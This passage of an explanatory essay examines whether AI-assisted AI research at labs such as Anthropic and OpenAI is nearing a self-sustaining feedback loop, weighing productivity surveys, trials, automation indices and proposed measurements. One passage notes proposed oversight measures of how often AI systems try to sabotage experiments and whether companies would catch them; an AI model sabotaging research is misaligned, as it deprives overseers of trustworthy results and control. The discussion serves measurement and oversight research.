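| r | Where it comes from | Gain in research needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 19% |
| 0.96 | OpenAI's staff and computing | 16% |
| 1 | Cunningham and colleagues | 15% |
| 1.07 | Tadepalli | 14% |
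| 1.26 | Computer vision, with published papers | 12% |
| 1.89 | Language models, with published papers | 8% |

With an r of 1.89, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent, so the observed 9 per cent would be enough. It would be enough for any r above about 1.8, a value well inside the range Ho and Whitfill give for language models.

But these values of r are based on different measures of research effort, and not all of them are compatible with the rest of the calculation. The value of 1.89 is the return to a 1 per cent increase in published papers, while the 9 per cent is a gain in the productivity of one lab's engineers. The value of 0.83 comes from a different field. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.96 is the best match because it is also based on a lab's staff and computing, and using it barely changes Cunningham and colleagues' threshold.

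The 9 per cent figure is also probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think that Anthropic's staff very likely overestimated their gains, and that even an accurate figure would overstate the effect on research, because labour is only one of the inputs. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill's figures suggest, making it four times as productive raises total effort by only about 1.6 times, or about 3 per cent for each of the 16 points. At that rate, r would have to be above 5 for the loop to sustain itself, which is higher than any of the estimates for AI research.

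### What the average hides

The threshold may be closer than this, mainly because 9 per cent is an average and Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising. The latest models may therefore add more per point than earlier ones did.

If the gain from each extra point rose steadily from zero at Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 17 per cent at Opus 4.8, the average would still be about 9 per cent. But the gain would have passed 15 per cent about two points before Opus 4.8, so the loop would already be sustaining itself, even with an r of 1. If the average were really 3 per cent, a gain that rose in the same way would reach only about 6 per cent at Opus 4.8.

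The average is also consistent with a fall. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, at the same time as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If most of the fourfold gain came from engineers learning to use such agents, later improvements to the models may have added little. To tell a rise from a fall, a lab would have to compare how much research its staff get done with each new model with how much similar staff get done with the previous one.

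## Measuring how much AI already contributes to AI research

AI companies and outside researchers have measured how much AI speeds people up, how much of the work it does, and what research it can do alone. But no lab seems to have published a comparison of what its staff achieve with successive models.

### How much AI speeds people up

The most reliable way to measure a speed-up is a randomised trial. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards they believed it had saved them about 20 per cent of their time. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's AI, but it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up.

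Most of the newer figures are such estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey, published in May 2026, in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff estimated is also a self-report. It comes from the system card (a published test report) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear. The fourfold figure may be higher because Anthropic's staff had a better model, or because they were inclined to rate their own company's product favorably.

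METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, criticises this kind of evidence and cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. The review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Mythos Preview.

Counting output avoids relying on people's memory but has other problems. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But according to Tom's Hardware, the company calls lines of code a poor proxy for output and says the figure almost certainly overstates the real gain.

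Even an accurate measure of coding speed would overstate the effect on research, because the rest of the work takes as long as before. Suppose an engineer spends half the week coding and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. The week's work now takes 55 per cent of a week, so the engineer is 1.8 times as productive. Even a tool that wrote code instantly would only double the engineer's productivity. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has encountered the limit, because people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

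People also change what they do when AI makes a task faster. A researcher might use an agent to make ten charts in an hour, when making them by hand would have taken two days, and report a 16-fold speed-up. That overstates the benefit if, without AI, the researcher would have made only the two charts that mattered.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic also tracks the share of its research and development that Claude does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI (2026), which proposed it in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*. (O\*NET is a database of the tasks that make up American jobs.) Epoch AI divided the work of an AI lab into more than 60 tasks, from choosing research directions to watching over training runs, and rated how far AI had automated each one:

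| Level | What AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | Occasional help, such as looking things up |
| 2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything |
| 3 | Does large parts under close direction |
| 4 | Leads, doing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

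Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic applied the scale to its internal work records, including Slack messages. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at level 3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached level 5.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. Epoch AI also calls its original ratings quite subjective. Whether a task is rated level 3 or 4 depends on what counts as close direction, and a small change in that judgement could move a lot of work from one level to the other.

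The index also measures who does the work, not how much more gets done. If Claude starts doing a quarter of the tasks and staff use the time saved to check its results, the index rises a lot even though research speeds up very little.

A rough calculation shows how hard it is to tell from the index whether the threshold has been met. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only people can do has to shrink at a rate of at least about 0.335 a year, on his main assumptions. If we count every task that Claude leads as one that AI can do, the human-only share at Anthropic fell from about 99 to 74 per cent in six months, a rate of 0.58 a year, which is well above his threshold. But some of the improvement came from more training computation, and Tadepalli credits only 46 per cent of recent capability gains to better software. With the same adjustment, the rate is 0.27, which is too slow.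 Both rates rest on one six-month change, and they treat work that a person still supervises as fully automated.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

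By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices it charges outside customers, and the top tenth of users were using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less total time than humans worked.

If an agent's workday were worth as much as a researcher's, and AI could do enough of the tasks, OpenAI would already have more than the twofold AI labour that a lab with an r of 1.5 needs to cross the threshold. But running time doesn't measure how much work agents get done. In Tadepalli's formula, even 3.1 workdays of AI labour as good as a researcher's would multiply research by only 1.6 if AI could do a fifth of the tasks, and by 3.2 if it could do half. OpenAI's figures don't include the share of tasks AI can do, which matters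 as much as the hours.

OpenAI's figures give some idea of what the agents can't do. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at tasks with a clear outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, though OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

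One of its smaller observations may be more informative. Attendance has fallen this year at the office hours several teams held for researchers whose experiments had broken, and one team has stopped holding them. AI saves time for the people who would have given this help as well as for those who needed it, so a survey that asks researchers only about their own tasks would miss part of the gain.

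### What AI can do alone

Tests of AI working by itself are easier to repeat, and they show fast progress. In one benchmark, CORE-Bench, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup might be smaller on the training code Anthropic uses every day, because engineers have probably already found most of the large savings there.

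Choosing what to do next is closer to the part of research that people still control. In another Anthropic study, Mythos Preview's suggestion for the next step beat the human researcher's 64 per cent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues note that the figure for Claude models released in 2025 was 50 per cent. But Anthropic picked the 129 moments it tested because the researcher's choice left room for improvement, so the result doesn't show that the model chooses better than researchers in general.

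The results are also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but seldom solve complex debugging problems. They cite a study in which reviewers rated AI-written research ideas highly compared with human ones. They also cite a study of four attempts at fully autonomous research, which found weaknesses in judgement and execution. The two studies are compatible, because an idea that reviewers rate highly can still fail when someone tries it.

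METR's time horizon puts many such tasks on a single scale, but the best models have reached the end of it. Anthropic quotes METR's finding that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. To find the task length at which a model begins to fail half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for the model. Once few of those are left, models with horizons of 20 and 200 hours get nearly the same score.

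Adding longer tasks to a benchmark would extend its scale but wouldn't necessarily make the tasks more like research. Epoch AI contrasts adjusting a small model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and without a clear criterion for success. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that we can use benchmark scores to see that automation is getting closer, but not how far away it is.

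### Why none of these is the quantity needed

All these figures describe how useful AI is now. The threshold depends on how much more useful the next improvement will make it.

Suppose AI makes researchers at one lab four times as productive, and a model that scored one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would raise their output by another 5 per cent. At a second lab, AI makes researchers only 1.3 times as productive, but each extra point would add 20 per cent. If r is 1, a point has to add about 15 per cent for progress to sustain its own acceleration. Only the second lab has crossed that threshold, although a survey of current productivity gains would show a larger gain at the first.

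Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for this term, because studies of AI's usefulness don't report results in a way that shows the effect of a given increase in capability. They want a trial that compares a better model with a worse one, whereas METR's trial compared AI with no AI.

Such a trial would have to be large. In METR's trial, the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent, because some tasks take far longer than others for reasons unrelated to AI. If two models are five ECI points apart and each point adds 9 per cent to productivity, as in Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, people with the better model would be 54 per cent more productive. If each point adds 15 per cent, they would be twice as productive. A trial of METR's size could probably distinguish between these two gains. For models only one point apart, the difference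 between the gains is a fifth as large, so the trial would need about 25 times as many tasks, or roughly 6,000.

A lab could save money by comparing models that are further apart, but it would learn only an average, which could hide a rise or a fall between them. It would also have to choose tasks that matter to research as a whole, since faster coding adds little when a shortage of chips is delaying experiments.

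Cunningham and colleagues suggest an indirect method that doesn't require a trial. Like Ho and Whitfill, they use the share of a lab's budget spent on running AI researchers to estimate how much a gain in AI labour adds to research effort. From older work on the trade-off between training a better model and running a model for longer, they infer that one ECI point is roughly equivalent to having 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. Multiplying that figure by the budget share gives the gain in research effort per ECI point.

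If r is 1 and a point is worth 30 per cent more AI researchers, the lab crosses the threshold when it spends about half of its research budget running them. If a point is worth only 15 per cent more, it would have to spend almost the whole budget on them.

Nobody outside the labs knows what share of their research compute is used to run coding models. OpenAI reported a 100-fold rise in its share, but that could have been from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.3 to 30 per cent. The range of 15 to 30 per cent is also shaky. Cunningham and colleagues warn that it is out of date and combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models. Still, this method reduces a very hard question to a figure that every lab could calculate.

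### Measurements that could close the gap

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and of the effects of that automation. About half concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments and whether a company would catch them. The others overlap with what Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish. The table lists the proposals most relevant to the threshold.

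| Measurement | Who proposes it | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train models since 2024 | Cunningham and colleagues | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and so r |
| Yearly fall in the computation needed for a given score on tests of AI research | Chan and colleagues | Whether efficiency is growing in the abilities the loop depends on |
| Spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | Cunningham and colleagues | How fast research effort is growing, and AI's share of it |
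| Randomised trials of extra capability | Cunningham and colleagues | How much a better model adds to research |
| People, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Chan and colleagues | What people still contribute |
| Automatic records of how researchers spend their time | Chan and colleagues | Which parts of the work are becoming bottlenecks |
| Researchers with randomly assigned computing budgets | Ho and Whitfill | How far extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips |

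The spending figures would probably be the most useful for the effort, because a lab already has them and they are relevant to both r and the gain from better models. Chan and colleagues also consider compute use and the share of spending that goes to compute relatively straightforward to track. But a rising share doesn't by itself mean more automation, since buying more chips for experiments would also raise it. The figures therefore have to list the compute for running AI researchers separately.

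The trials and the experiments with computing budgets would be more convincing, but they are disruptive. Researchers whose budgets are randomly cut lose months of work, and their employer may fall behind a rival. Cunningham and colleagues suggest reducing the disruption by using AI researchers instead of people. A lab could give identical groups of agents different amounts of compute and compare their findings. This would show how much compute limits AI researchers, though not necessarily how much it limits human ones.

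Companies have reason to keep many of these figures private, because spending patterns can reveal strategy. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Totals would obscure the figures of the lab closest to the threshold, but they would be useful if labs that learn from each other cross the threshold together before any of them does so alone.

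*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that Chan and colleagues' measures lag behind automation, and that nobody has said what values should cause alarm. The first objection applies to some measures more than others. Efficiency gains show up only after the research has succeeded, but Chan and colleagues use tests of ability as a leading indicator, since a model can usually do a task in a test before a lab relies on it. The second objection is harder to answer. Cunningham and colleagues' condition gives a critical value of 1 for the product of their three terms, but this marks where acceleration begins to sustain itself, which may be well before or well after the point at which a lab loses track of what its AI systems are doing.

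Full automation of AI research would be a poor warning sign, because research could accelerate substantially before AI can do all of it. METR's review criticises Anthropic's risk report for overlooking this possibility, and Epoch AI makes the same point about its own scale.

### Whether the threshold could be seen coming

Fermi's group predicted the layer at which their pile would become critical by plotting a quantity that would fall to zero there. Cunningham and colleagues want something similar for AI, which would mean estimating the strength of the feedback loop, tracking it over time and working out when it might cross 1. They think this is arguably the most important measurement in the field.

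The same arithmetic applies here as in a pile. On their figures, a gain of 9 per cent per point against a requirement of 15 per cent gives the loop a strength of 0.6. Each improvement that people make on their own then leads to 2.5 improvements in total, including the original. As the strength approaches 1, this multiple grows without limit and its inverse falls steadily to zero. If a lab measured strengths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for three successive models, a straight line through the points would reach 1 two models later.

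But small measurement errors change the prediction a lot. The best straight line puts the crossing at the next model if the third reading should have been 0.8, and six models away if it should have been 0.4. An error of 0.2 in strength corresponds to three percentage points of productivity per ECI point, which is half the gap between the two versions of the present estimate, 9 per cent and 3 per cent.

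Fermi's pile also changed very little between readings, apart from the added layers. Between models, an AI lab hires people, buys chips, reorganises its teams and learns to use its agents better, and each of these can change the strength of the loop. The lab may also need months to find out how much a new model has helped, and by then it has a newer one.

The pile also had a steady neutron source, whereas the human contribution to AI research changes over time. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's report doesn't separate recent progress due to the feedback loop from progress due to more chips, more data and human-led research. Without that breakdown, nobody can calculate the multiple, even if overall progress is easy to see.

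Watching for acceleration would give a late warning, because a lab that has just crossed the threshold can look much like one that hasn't. In Burtsev's model, a small lead grows more slowly at a realistic pace of research than the delay alone would require. Suppose efficiency triples every year, each doubling makes the next one twice as hard, and improvements take half a year to feed back into research. A small lead would then take about 20 years to double with a reproduction number of 1.05, and about two years with a reproduction number of 1.5. If the number stayed just above 1, a late warning would do little harm because so little would be happening. The danger is that the number keeps rising while everyone waits for visible acceleration.

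Burtsev concludes that the slope of a benchmark can't settle the matter, and that researchers need to estimate the gain from AI and the growing difficulty of research over several development cycles. A lab that had to stop using its newest model as a research assistant for a few weeks might help with this by comparing how much its staff got done before, during and after. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its model Astra after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. In the following week, the number of chips allotted to models of that class fell by 59 per cent in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop. These figures don't allow a before-and-after comparison of research because they measure chip use, not what the researchers discovered.

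A lab could also withhold each new model from a random half of its teams for a month. This would slow its progress somewhat, but it would provide the missing number with every release, and an extrapolation needs a series of these measurements. They would be noisy at first, for the same reason that METR's trial was. They would also apply only to that lab, so other labs would have to do the same before anyone could estimate the strength of the loop across the industry.

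### How people read the evidence

The companies see a real but limited speed-up. Many OpenAI staff have the impression that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, and OpenAI says its findings fit that impression. But it doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as measures such as the amount of code. As AI takes over the easier tasks, OpenAI expects the remaining tasks and computing power to become the bottlenecks. It is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

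Chan and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand over almost all their coding to AI. This is compatible with OpenAI's caution, since an engineer can hand over all the coding and still spend the day deciding what to build and checking whether it works.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd looks for signs of acceleration outside the labs. The clearest would be an upward bend in benchmark scores, and he asks whether Mythos Preview breaks from a trend that had already sped up in early 2024. He also looks at the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips, because each chip then does more valuable work. He thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.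 These signs are useful because they don't depend on what companies choose to report, but a higher price could equally come from more customers or a shortage of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is still too weak to sustain itself, but they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold in the near future. Todd asks how much progress has sped up, while they ask whether that speedup causes further speedup, so they could both be right about the present and still expect different things next year.

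Forecasts vary more. In a METR study from August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) estimated the chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help.

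The two forecasts differ partly because AI progressed rapidly in the nine months between them, but they also concern different events. A system that built its successor alone, at the same pace and cost as people do now, would fulfil Clark's prediction without speeding up progress. Effective compute could also grow three times as fast while people still chose every experiment.
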